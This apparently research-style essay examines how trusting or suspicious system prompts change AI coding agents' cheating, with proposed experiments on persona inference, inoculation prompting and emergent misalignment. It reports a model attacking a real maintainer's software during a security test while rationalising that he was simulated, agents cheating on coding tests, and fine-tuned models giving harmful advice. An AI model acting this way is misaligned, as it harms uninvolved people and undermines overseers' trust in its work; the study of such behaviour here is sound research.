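In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the test. Its reasoning had included the false claim that the maintainer was part of a simulation. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

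In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulated environment, where nothing the model did could reach the real internet. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step of the attack and made up to 16 edits, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the model was working on the real internet. In some runs the model then continued the task for up to 50 turns, and in others it answered direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

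The edits changed the facts but kept the task and the operator's manner the same, which is the reverse of a tone experiment. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the test. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run, so the changed facts had no measurable effect on its behaviour.

When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, on top of the 16 edits, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, far less often than with the edits alone. This is a good reason to list instructions separately from facts, even when the facts seem to make the instruction obvious.

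A model may give the right answer about its situation and still not act on it. If the trusting and suspicious prompts produce the same answers about monitoring, that is reassuring, but the model may still respond to a difference it doesn't report. If the answers differ, the difference may be unrelated to the cheating.

The wording of the questions also matters. Six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

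A model's answers can also become biased once a task is under way. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer and counted how often they appeared in the models' answers. In one common example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, although a person using such a tool would have the same file. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task progressed. An experimenter should therefore ask the model about the prompt both before the task starts and partway through.

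Anthropic's replays suggest that the same information can have a large effect if it comes earlier. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in 13% when researchers first added a warning to its notes that its actions could harm real people. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

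Anthropic calls this "momentum". The model's own progress notes had led it to treat its plan as sound. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because a warning about harm is close to an instruction. Even so, a tone experiment should place statements about monitoring before the agent starts work, and in the same position in every version.

The AISI replays are also a reason to include a question about testing in the list. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its conduct. The researchers think this may explain part of the improvement over earlier Anthropic models. A suspicious notice could well make a coding agent suspect a test too, and that alone might make it cheat less.

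### Repairing "Trust Over Fear"

WUJI's comparison of trusting and threatening prompts shows what goes wrong when tone and content change together. The study counted investigative steps and hidden issues, which are software faults that the task description had not mentioned. Over five runs of nine scenarios, the agent found an average of 48.2 hidden issues per run with the trusting prompt, 42.4 with the threatening prompt and 38.6 with no motivational prompt. The increase over no motivational prompt was statistically significant for the trusting prompt (25%, p = 0.016) but not for the threatening one.

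The trusting prompt included a five-step debugging method, a four-level framework for thinking about problems, and ideas from Daoist, Zen and Stoic philosophy. The threatening prompt had no debugging method. It also included the statement "Asking = weakness", which is an insult but also an instruction not to ask.

Arranging the results by tone and method shows which arms, or experimental conditions, are missing:

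| Tone | Hidden issues without the method | Hidden issues with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Not tested | 48.2 |
| Neutral | 38.6 | Not tested |
| Threatening | 42.4 | Not tested |

The most valuable addition would be a neutral prompt with the debugging method. If the model also found about 48 hidden issues with that prompt, the method would explain the gain and the trusting tone would add nothing. A trusting prompt without the method would test whether trust alone produces the gain. A threatening prompt with the method would show whether threats undo the benefit of good instructions, which matters to anyone who already uses both. The philosophy and the four-level framework should be in every prompt or in none, and placebo text should make up any difference in length.

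WUJI acknowledges that the study can't separate these components, and suggests that the structured method may have had a larger effect than the emotional tone. That seems the more likely explanation.

The null result for threats is also much weaker than it appears. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the prompts had no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant only if it is below 0.05. The study compared threats with no motivational prompt using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs up the five runs and ranks the differences. If the prompts had no real effect, the five differences would have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The most extreme result is for all five to favour the same prompt, which happens in two of those patterns. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, so this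 test could not have given a significant result however well the threats worked.

The agent found more hidden issues on average with the trusting prompt than with the threatening one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.249), so the study did not establish that trust helps the agent find more of them. The agent did take significantly more steps with the trusting prompt, as one would expect from the debugging method.

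The same paper reports an even larger benefit, 59%, from an earlier two-arm experiment, but the result is hard to interpret because the paper credits the trusting agent with 51 hidden issues and only 33 issues in total. The author also designed the trusting prompt, wrote the scenarios and decided which issues in that experiment counted as hidden. A better study would give the agents' findings to graders who didn't know which prompt had produced them.

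With those fixes, the experiment could show whether trust itself improves debugging, but not whether it does so by suggesting a more diligent character.

### Why fixed facts still leak information

Two descriptions that are true in exactly the same circumstances can still tell a listener different things. McKenzie and Nelson (2003), in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, asked people to describe a cup with water up to the halfway mark. People were more likely to call it "half full" if it had been empty before, and "half empty" if it had been full. Listeners who heard one of these descriptions drew the corresponding conclusion about whether the cup had started out empty or full.

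Sher and McKenzie (2006) developed this idea in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. Let A and B be two equivalent descriptions, and let C be some background condition, such as the cup having been full. If speakers choose A more often when C holds than when it doesn't, hearing A makes C more probable than hearing B does:

if p(A | C) > p(A | not C), then p(C | A) > p(C | B)

This follows from Bayes' rule when the speaker must choose one of the two descriptions. So a listener who responds differently to equivalent frames isn't necessarily irrational, since the speaker's choice may be good evidence.

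The problem is worse for a system prompt, because statements of trust and doubt aren't even logically equivalent. "We trust you" and "We doubt you" report different opinions of the agent, and the operator's opinion is itself a fact. An experimenter can keep the monitoring and penalties fixed, but can't vary how much trust the prompt expresses without also changing that opinion.

The earlier arithmetic shows what this does to persona inference. Write t for the tone, f for the stated facts and c for a persona. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to":

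p(c | t, f) ∝ p(t | c, f) p(c | f)

If both prompts state the same facts, the last term, p(c | f), is the same for both. But p(t | c, f), the probability that an operator would use this tone with such an agent in this situation, can still depend on the agent's character. If every operator in question has an engineer read every change, but the suspicious notice still has a likelihood ratio of three, it triples the odds that the agent cuts corners, as it did before the prompt mentioned monitoring.

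Emotion-like states also remain a possible explanation when the prompt states the facts. "We doubt you will do this work honestly" is just as unkind when the agent knows exactly who will read its changes. If the doubt activates a state like desperation, and that state makes cheating more likely, there is no reason to expect that stating the facts would remove the effect.

A persistent effect could also come from what the operator seems to want, or from a familiar story about a mistrusted worker who behaves as badly as expected. The many wordings can help distinguish these explanations from persona inference, because they will vary in how harsh they sound and in how badly they reflect on the agent. If cheating follows the readers' judgements of the agent's character more closely than their ratings of harshness, persona inference becomes somewhat more likely. But harsher prompts will usually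 also reflect worse on the agent, since people are seldom harsh about workers they think well of. To separate the two properly, the experimenter needs prompts that are equally harsh but differ in what the harshness reveals about the agent.

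## Changing what the prompt is evidence of

The same distrustful sentence can reveal a lot about an agent in one prompt and nothing in another. If persona inference causes the framing effect, its size should depend on how much the sentence reveals. An experimenter can test this by keeping the distrustful wording and changing how much it reveals about the agent, or by changing the other information the model has about the agent.

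The table shows four ways to change what the prompt is evidence of. It uses the hypothetical agent whose cheating rose from 12.5% to 16.8% when a suspicious notice had a likelihood ratio of three.

| Arm | Text in the prompt | Likelihood ratio of the notice | Cheating if persona inference is the only route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notice | We doubt you will do this work honestly. | 3 | 16.8% |
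| Different addressee | To the billing agent: We doubt you will do this work honestly. | About 1 | About 12.5% |
| Explained away | We doubt you will do this work honestly. A script picked this notice at random. | 1 | 12.5% |
| Character stated | A full description of a careful engineer, then the original notice | 3, but with nothing left to infer | 10% |
| Other evidence varied | A good or bad work record, then the original notice | 3 | Depends on the record |

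Each arm also needs a version with a neutral notice. The tone effect is the difference in cheating between the suspicious and neutral versions, and this is the number to compare across arms.

### The same words about someone else

In the first arm, the notice is addressed to a different AI or quoted in a document that the coding agent reads. A careful engineer is about as likely as a corner-cutter to come across a notice meant for someone else, so the likelihood ratio should be close to one and the tone effect should nearly disappear.

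Some evidence about the coding agent may remain. An operator who doubts the billing agent may well doubt its other agents too, and if both agents run on the same model, one's bad reputation is evidence about the other. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, for example, the coding agent would cheat in 13.0% of runs. The best addressee is therefore an agent from another company, built on a different model.

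If surface wording caused the effect, the effect should remain almost unchanged, because the words are still there. An emotional effect could partly remain, since the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also respond to the feelings of users and fictional characters, and an insult to another agent might activate them. The effect of an implied request would probably weaken, because the operator is no longer hinting at what it wants from the coding agent. This arm is therefore a good test of surface wording, but it does little to distinguish persona inference from an implied request.

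*The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) makes a related comparison in financial analysis. It uses short descriptions of investors, such as a risk manager or a deep-value investor, and assigns the same outlook either to the assistant or to the user. In one arm, the description influences which passages of a company filing the model receives, so any difference in the answers could come from different evidence. Another arm guards against this by giving the model the same passages for every description.

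### Explaining the notice away

The second arm keeps the notice addressed to the coding agent but adds that a script picked it at random. A randomly chosen notice has a likelihood ratio of one, so the cheating rate should return to 12.5%.

This assumes that the model treats the explanation as true. If it assigns only 80% probability to the notice being random, it should behave like a mixture of the two cases, with a cheating rate of 0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 16.8%, or 13.4%. A small remaining effect is therefore compatible with persona inference.

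If tone affects the model's behaviour only through surface wording, the effect should remain when the prompt explains that the tone was chosen at random. Adding any sentence might weaken the effect, so this arm needs its own placebo, such as "A script saved this notice at midnight." If the random-choice sentence removes the tone effect and the midnight sentence doesn't, the meaning of the explanation must matter.

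Implied requests are harder to rule out, because the agent can't infer what the operator wants from a randomly chosen notice either. One solution is to add a version in which the operator deliberately sends the notice to every agent, whatever its record. The notice then doesn't single out this agent, but the agent can still infer the operator's wishes from it, so an effect of an implied request should persist. Unlike the random version, this one may still suggest that agents of this kind are unreliable. If the effect disappears in both versions, an implied request is an unlikely cause. Telling the agent what the operator wants would be cleaner in principle, but it might stop the cheating altogether, as a single clarifying sentence did in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks.

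To separate persona inference from emotion, which a random notice may also weaken, it helps to write notices whose warmth and diagnosticity point in opposite directions:

- "You took shortcuts on your last job, and we are delighted to have you back." This is kind, but it is strong evidence of a corner-cutter.
- "Our manager calls every agent a cheat, including the best ones." This is harsh, but it reveals little about the agent.

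Persona inference predicts more cheating after the first notice and little change after the second. If the notice instead works by making the agent desperate, the first should not increase cheating, but the second might. The agent could also take the kind notice as a sign that nobody minds shortcuts, so both versions should state the same penalty for taking them.

### Stating the character outright

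The third arm describes the Assistant's character so fully that the notice's tone adds no evidence about it. If the prompt convinces the model that the Assistant is the careful engineer, the odds on the corner-cutter are zero, and tripling them leaves them at zero. The agent should then cheat in 10% of runs with either notice. If the prompt instead convinces the model that the Assistant is the corner-cutter, the agent should cheat in 60% of runs with either notice.

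Real descriptions will be less convincing than that. Suppose the description of a careful engineer only reduces the probability of the corner-cutter from 5% to 1%. The suspicious notice then raises it to 2.9%, and cheating goes from 10.5% to 11.5%. Persona inference still predicts a smaller tone effect, which here falls from 4.3 points to about 1. Emotion, surface wording and implied requests could all affect a careful engineer too, so a tone effect that works through any of them should mostly remain when the description is added.

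Political scientists use a similar design when they suspect that a treatment works by changing a particular belief. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) compare respondents who receive only the treatment with others who are also told the value of the suspected mediator, the variable through which the treatment may work. In the second group, the treatment can't change the mediator, and any remaining effect is the controlled direct effect. Subtracting it from the total effect gives the eliminated effect. In the coding example, the mediator is the inferred character. The total effect is 4.3 points and the controlled direct effect is about 1 point, so the eliminated effect is about 3.3 points.

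But the eliminated effect can be large even when the treatment doesn't change the mediator. Suppose the suspicious notice leaves the probability of the corner-cutter at 5% but makes a corner-cutter resentful, so that it cheats 90% of the time instead of 60%. Suppose also that the notice doesn't affect the careful engineer. Overall cheating rises by 1.5 percentage points, and the rise vanishes when the prompt describes a careful engineer. An experimenter who tested only that description would wrongly attribute the whole effect to persona inference. Testing a description of a corner-cutter would reveal the mistake, because the notice would still raise cheating, by 30 points. The experiment should therefore test a description of each character.

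A description such as "You are a careful engineer who never games a test" can also act as an instruction, and may stop the agent from cheating whatever the tone. A biography that shows the engineer's habits in other kinds of work is less direct. The experimenter can also add an arm that gives the instruction without a character. If the tone effect disappears in that arm too, the instruction may be responsible. If the description stops all cheating, the description arm is uninformative because there is no cheating left for tone to change.

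### Varying how much else the prompt reveals

The fourth arm keeps the notice the same and changes how much the model already knows about the agent. How far a piece of evidence shifts a belief depends on what was already known. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, illustrates this with evidence that favours one hypothesis over another by 13 to 1. If the two start out equally likely, the evidence raises the favoured hypothesis from 50% to 93%. If the favoured hypothesis is already 13 times as likely, the same evidence raises it only from 93% to 99.4%.

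For the coding agent, the prior evidence could be a record of its earlier work. The next table assumes that a very good record divides the odds of the corner-cutter by 10, a poor one multiplies them by 10, and a terrible one multiplies them by 1,000. The suspicious notice has a likelihood ratio of three throughout.

| Record in the prompt | Cheating with neutral notice | Cheating with suspicious notice | Tone effect |
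|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 10.3% | 10.8% | 0.5 points |
| None | 12.5% | 16.8% | 4.3 points |
| Poor | 27.2% | 40.6% | 13.4 points |
| Terrible | 59.1% | 59.7% | 0.6 points |

The notice has the largest effect when the model is unsure about the character and almost none when the record makes the character clear. The other routes don't naturally predict this pattern. A simple effect of emotion or wording might multiply the odds of cheating by the same factor whatever the record, which would raise cheating in the last row from 59.1% to 67.1%.

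The record should come from a different kind of task, such as writing reports. A record of faked coding tests would also show the agent how to fake them. The same problem made the repeated cheating in Roth and colleagues' Wordle games hard to interpret.

*Thin Evidence, Thick Priors* (Balasubramanian, 2026) applied this design to financial advice. The study asked Llama 3.1 8B how much of an investor's portfolio should be in shares. It combined 100 financial profiles, 138 descriptions of the investor and seven disclosure conditions, ranging from eight financial facts to none, giving 96,600 prompts. With all eight facts, the recommendations for two investors with identical finances differed by 4.78 percentage points on average. With no facts, they differed by 10.34 points, or 2.16 times as much (95% interval 1.69 to 2.79). With one fact, the gap was already 1.69 times as large as with all eight,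 so most of the increase occurred before the last fact was removed.

Identity explained 5% of the variation in advice within a profile when the prompt included all the facts, and 96% when it included none. The second figure is high partly because the 100 profiles produce identical prompts without the facts, leaving little except identity to vary, so the change in the gap is a better guide.

The model's explanations suggest that it was using identity to infer the missing facts. When the prompt gave no financial information, the model cited invented incomes, debts and savings, which were more often unfavourable for larger households. Household size was also the only attribute whose influence grew reliably as the prompt included fewer facts. A conference version had reported more interactions of this kind, but most lost statistical significance when Balasubramanian clustered the standard errors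 by persona to account for similarities among prompts about the same investor. A small gender gap remained even at full disclosure.

Balasubramanian also found that a linear classifier could identify the investor's gender from the activations at every layer, yet ablating the gender direction at five layers left the overall identity gap unchanged. Gender was only one part of the investor's identity, so this result doesn't show that the model ignored identity. Similarly, an experimenter who removed a single "honesty" direction from a coding agent and saw no change could wrongly conclude that character had no effect on the agent's behaviour.

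The study is about the user's identity, so it offers a design to follow but no evidence about the Assistant. In the coding experiment, the suspicious or neutral tone would replace the investor's identity, and the agent's work record would replace the financial facts.

Identity may also have mattered more without the facts because the prompt was shorter, so the description of the investor made up more of it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) raises the same concern about simulated survey respondents. It hides the three attributes that best predict GPT-5-mini's answers, and any change could come from the missing information or simply from the shorter prompt. In the coding experiment, replacing missing parts of the work record with irrelevant text of equal length would control for prompt length.

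Dilution probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. In Balasubramanian's study, stating only the investor's appetite for risk brought the identity gap into the range seen with two to seven generic facts. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) found that GPT-4o assumed men had greater financial resources than women with otherwise identical profiles. Adding the person's district sharply reduced the overall gap, but adding their caste did not. Both additions made the prompt longer, so the kind of information seems to matter more than the amount of text.

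The experimenter also has to decide how much evidence to add. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) plans to have 0%, about 10%, about 50% or 100% of a long conversation reveal a persona, and then to add an explicit description of the identity. It predicts that the description will matter less as the conversation reveals more. That makes sense if the description is strong evidence on its own, but the effect of a weak notice could at first grow as the conversation reveals more, as it does between the second and third rows of the table.

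The same plan treats an early plateau, where 10% has as much effect as 100%, as a sign of an on-off trigger. But a Bayesian reader could also produce an early plateau, because a few pages of consistent evidence may make it nearly certain. Much smaller doses, such as one or two sentences, would be more informative.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also change what a behaviour is evidence of during training. When they fine-tune a model on code with hidden security flaws that nobody asked for, it can become malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The persona selection model explains this by what the code implies about the assistant's character. A malicious assistant might write such code 90% of the time and a helpful one 1% of the time, so each example favours the malicious assistant by 90 to 1. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a security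 class, a helpful assistant might write it 80% of the time. The ratio then falls to about 1.1, so the same code is almost no evidence of the assistant's character.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general technique. They added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and then tested the model without it. Emergent misalignment almost disappeared, although the model still learned to write insecure code. They suggest that the prompt already accounts for the apparent malice in the examples, so training changes the ordinary Assistant less.

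Their control prompts show that the prompt's content mattered. A prompt telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a placebo with very similar wording, which said only that users often ask for code, did not.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples made the model less likely to speak Spanish later, about as effectively as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. The name could work only through what the model had learned about Bob. The result for Alice was weaker, and it is unclear why.

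*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses explaining away as a difference of log-probabilities:

A(x, y) = log p(y | x, request) − log p(y | x, no request)

Here y is the response to a prompt x, and A measures how much more likely that response becomes when the prompt explicitly requests the bad behaviour. If a request raises the probability of insecure code from 1% to 50%, A is log 50, or about 3.9. A is a log-likelihood ratio that compares two prompts rather than two characters, so it measures how well the request accounts for the behaviour without assuming that the model infers a character.

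Inoculation may also work for other reasons. Tan and colleagues also describe it in terms of optimisation pressure: when the prompt already makes the model produce the behaviour, training has little left to change. Anthropic gives the same explanation in its summary of a related study, which found that the prompt had to be an explicit request for the bad behaviour and that irrelevant changes to the training prompt had a much smaller effect. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer a character, but it is compatible with the model doing so, because evidence the model already predicted shouldn't much change the character it infers for the Assistant either.

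Prompts that elicit the behaviour more strongly before training often inoculate better, as they should if optimisation pressure fully explains inoculation. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many of its inoculation prompts failed to elicit the unwanted behaviour from the original model, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that the strength of elicitation predicted a prompt's effectiveness well but could not explain all their results.

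Riché and Warncke are mainly concerned about a different explanation, which they call conditionalization. A model trained with the same prompt in every example may learn to misbehave only when that prompt is present, regardless of what the prompt means. In several of their seven setups, irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus, also suppressed some of the trained behaviour. Using many rephrasings of an inoculation prompt often weakened its effect, and removed it entirely in the insecure-code experiment. However, in a test with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the behaviour generalise more. Riché and Warncke still think that genuine inoculation is the main cause when the technique works well.

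Some prompts can still trigger the bad behaviour after inoculation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the question resembled a classroom request, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4.1 result is hard to explain with a simple persona account, because if requested code reveals nothing about character, training on it should not have created a malicious character for a classroom prompt to bring back. Perhaps the request explained only part of the behaviour, or the model learned a separate character for classroom prompts.

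A prompt can trigger the trained behaviour even when it tells the model not to show it. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters. Some of the resulting models identified as Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that negating an inoculation prompt often failed to stop the misaligned behaviour, although the results varied widely between training runs.

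The model may be doing more than matching words. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), suppressed behaviour returned more strongly when a prompt put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than any measure of the text alone. The evidence covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and is correlational, so the internal state may not be the cause.

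These findings also matter for experiments on deployed models, because developers have trained some of them with inoculation prompting. A suspicious notice that mentions cheating might resemble one of those training prompts and trigger cheating as a learned reaction. Addressing the notice to another agent or calling it random might not remove this effect, since prompts with the opposite meaning can also act as triggers.

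### Checking that the model can discount evidence

If the tone effect survives when the prompt explains that the notice was random, persona inference may not be the cause. Alternatively, the model may infer a character but fail to take the explanation into account.

There is good reason to worry about the second possibility. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how nine models combined their initial leanings with a candidate answer shown in the prompt. In log-odds, Bayes' rule gives the initial leaning a weight of one, but the models gave it between 0.20 and 0.65. If they treated a described character the same way, the third arm would be hard to interpret. In the earlier example, describing a careful engineer cuts the tone effect by about three quarters for a Bayesian model. If a model gave its prior beliefs half their proper weight, the effect would fall only from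 11 points to 7, even if tone affected behaviour only through the inferred persona.

Models can discount evidence in some settings, though. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a two-player game that involved counting coloured circles. The second player made an estimate, then saw a number from the first player, who had an easier version of the problem. The number was either deliberate advice or an answer the second player had secretly observed. Both models changed their estimates less in response to advice than to secretly observed answers. They also changed their estimates less when the players were competing than when they were cooperating, as people do.

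Wu and colleagues then varied how trustworthy a speaker was and what the speaker would gain from recommending a product. In these short scenarios, the judgements of models without extended reasoning correlated above 0.9 with people's. Reasoning models had lower correlations, from 0.64 to 0.87. On 300 real sponsored YouTube adverts, the language models' judgements correlated below 0.2 with those of a rational model of how much to trust each speaker. A prompt that drew attention to the speakers' intentions and incentives improved the match considerably.

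A model that discounts a biased source in a short puzzle may therefore fail to do so during a long coding task. The models in this study are also old, so its results can't replace testing the model used in the experiment. The experiment needs its own positive control, a case where successful discounting should produce a visible change in behaviour.

The coding task could include a note saying "Test 7 gives wrong results." The experimenter measures how often the agent ignores Test 7, then adds the sentence "A script picked this note at random" and measures again. An agent that can discount evidence should then ignore the test less often. The note should have the same position and length as the suspicious notice. The experimenter should measure what the agent does, since Mythos 5 accepted corrected facts when asked but went on attacking.

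If the agent stops ignoring Test 7 but still cheats more after a random suspicious notice, persona inference becomes a much less likely explanation. If it keeps ignoring Test 7, its failure to discount the notice is weak evidence about how the notice changes its behaviour.

A second control checks whether the task can detect persona inference. It replaces the mildly suspicious notice with much stronger evidence of bad character, such as a reviewer's report that the agent invented results in several earlier jobs. If this doesn't increase cheating, the absence of a tone effect in the other arms is hardly informative. The model may never infer a corner-cutting character from this kind of text, or it may cheat no more often when playing that character than when playing a careful engineer.

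## Checking whether a whole character has changed

Persona inference predicts that a suspicious notice will also change habits the notice doesn't mention, such as how carefully the agent checks its work. An experimenter can look for these changes by building a trait profile, which lists how often the agent does various things under each prompt.

Prompts can have this kind of effect. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, the biography of a research librarian led a model to hedge or decline coding tasks, although the biography contained no instruction to do so.

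### Building a trait profile

The profile should include the target behaviour (here, cheating on the tests), some behaviours that a corner-cutter should show more or less often than a careful engineer, and some that should be the same for both. The persona account predicts the size of each change as well as its direction:

change in a behaviour = change in p(corner-cutter) × (corner-cutter's rate − careful engineer's rate)

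In the running example, the notice raises the probability of the corner-cutter by 8.6 points, from 5% to 13.6%. The rate of each behaviour should therefore change by 8.6% of the gap between the two characters' rates. The rates in this table are hypothetical.

| Behaviour | Careful engineer | Corner-cutter | Neutral notice | Suspicious notice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats on the coding tests | 10% | 60% | 12.5% | 16.8% | +4.3 points |
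| Rereads a report before sending it | 80% | 20% | 77.0% | 71.8% | −5.2 points |
| Praises a user's weak essay | 20% | 50% | 21.5% | 24.1% | +2.6 points |
| Gets an arithmetic question right | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | None |
| Refuses to help build a weapon | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | None |

A narrow reaction to the notice would change only the first row. If the agent's work got worse in general, its arithmetic score would probably fall too.

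Rereading a report is a better behaviour to add than hiding a mistake because it has little to do with honesty. The notice expresses doubt about the agent's honesty, so an agent that hid mistakes might just be reacting to the subject of the notice. Each behaviour also needs to be tested in a fresh conversation with the same system prompt. If the experimenter tested for flattery after the coding task, any cheating by the agent would be in its context and would be much stronger evidence about its character than the notice.

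Test questions can overlap in less obvious ways. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation and risk-taking. To find overlap, they scored every sample answer on every other trait too, then removed or rewrote questions that measured more than one unintended trait.

The experimenter should measure the rates for the two characters rather than guess them. Some runs use a full biography of a careful engineer as the system prompt, others use a biography of a corner-cutter, and the experimenter measures the same behaviours in both. If persona inference is at work, the difference in each behaviour's rate between the suspicious and neutral notices should be roughly the same fraction of its difference between the biographies. A plot of the notice differences against the biography differences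 should then lie near a straight line through zero, with a slope of 0.086 in this example.

The biographies mustn't mention the measured behaviours. They should also share the coding task's setting, because the story had more effect than the assigned persona in Wang and colleagues' investigation games.

An emotion-like state could also affect many traits, so a third biography, of a careful engineer who is desperate about being distrusted, is useful. If the suspicious notice produces a profile closer to this engineer's than to the corner-cutter's, emotion becomes the better explanation.

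The expected changes are small. The experimenter would need about 1,100 runs with each notice to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5.2-point drop in rereading at the usual 5% significance level. Hunter and colleagues found that when they raised one trait, the others typically moved about a quarter as much. It makes sense to start with a notice that reflects much worse on the agent, and to combine several behaviours into one score.

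### Fixing the predictions in advance

When a profile covers dozens of behaviours, some will change by chance, and it is easy to invent a character afterwards that fits whatever changed. The experimenter should write down beforehand which behaviours they expect to increase, decrease or stay the same.

Intuition about people only moderately predicts which of a model's traits will change together. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) traces psychologists' long study of which traits people expect to find together, known as implicit personality theory. Hunter and colleagues tested whether correlations between human traits predict how fine-tuning a model on one trait affects its others. The rank correlation between predictions and results was 0.32, where 1 means a perfect match in order and 0 means no relationship. Some results were the opposite of what human psychology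 suggests. For example, training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

A system prompt's side effects in one model were much easier to predict from its side effects in other models, with a correlation of 0.83. A pilot study with the biographies, ideally on several models, is therefore a better basis for predictions than a theory of personality.

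A theory can still work well when it makes specific claims, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a person's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react, what they notice and whether they try. They trained copies of ten open-weight models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each copy learned reactions that stemmed from one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

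On a questionnaire about 96 situations, the trained models chose the reply matching their belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, even on kinds of question that the training hadn't covered. Copies trained on neutral reactions to the same events didn't show this pattern.

Before running each behavioural task, the researchers also predicted which pair of opposite beliefs would affect it most. They expected models trained to believe they were incapable to answer "I don't know" more often than models trained to believe they were capable, and this happened in all five sets of models tested. In four sets, the difference was between 6.8 and 15.8 points, while the other two pairs of beliefs made a difference of at most 3.2 points. In the fifth, the difference was 11.9 points, compared with 7.4 and 6.2 for the other pairs. If training had only made the models gloomy, all three pairs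 should have had about the same effect. The researchers also predicted that models trained to believe they were worthless would be less likely to state their needs, and this was true in every set.

The study also reports failed predictions among its 17 behavioural measures. Training a model to believe it was unlovable had no clear effect on its behaviour. Models with positive beliefs accepted bad deals more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The trained beliefs also didn't make the models more compliant with harmful requests, which they refused 94% to 100% of the time in every condition. Such a change can evidently affect many behaviours without weakening a model's safety training.

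The coding experiment could copy the comparison between beliefs by adding a notice that implies a different flaw, such as timidity. The experimenter might predict that this notice will make the agent ask for help more often but not affect how much it rereads, while the suspicious notice will affect only its rereading. The explanation that criticism makes the agent behave worse would not easily account for both results.

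### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence that a narrow cue can change a whole character comes from training. The best-known case is the emergent misalignment that follows training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on bad advice has the same effect. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect.

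The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This tool breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text it responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responded to jailbreaks in which the user tells the model to adopt a persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed those answers. Reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers sometimes mentioned such a character in their written reasoning, for example a "bad boy persona".

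In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering one of these features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after misalignment training. Steering randomly chosen features almost never produced misaligned answers.

This is good evidence that the effect can work through a character, but a single evil character doesn't seem to explain all of it. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, whereas steering it with a sarcasm feature did make it less accurate. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

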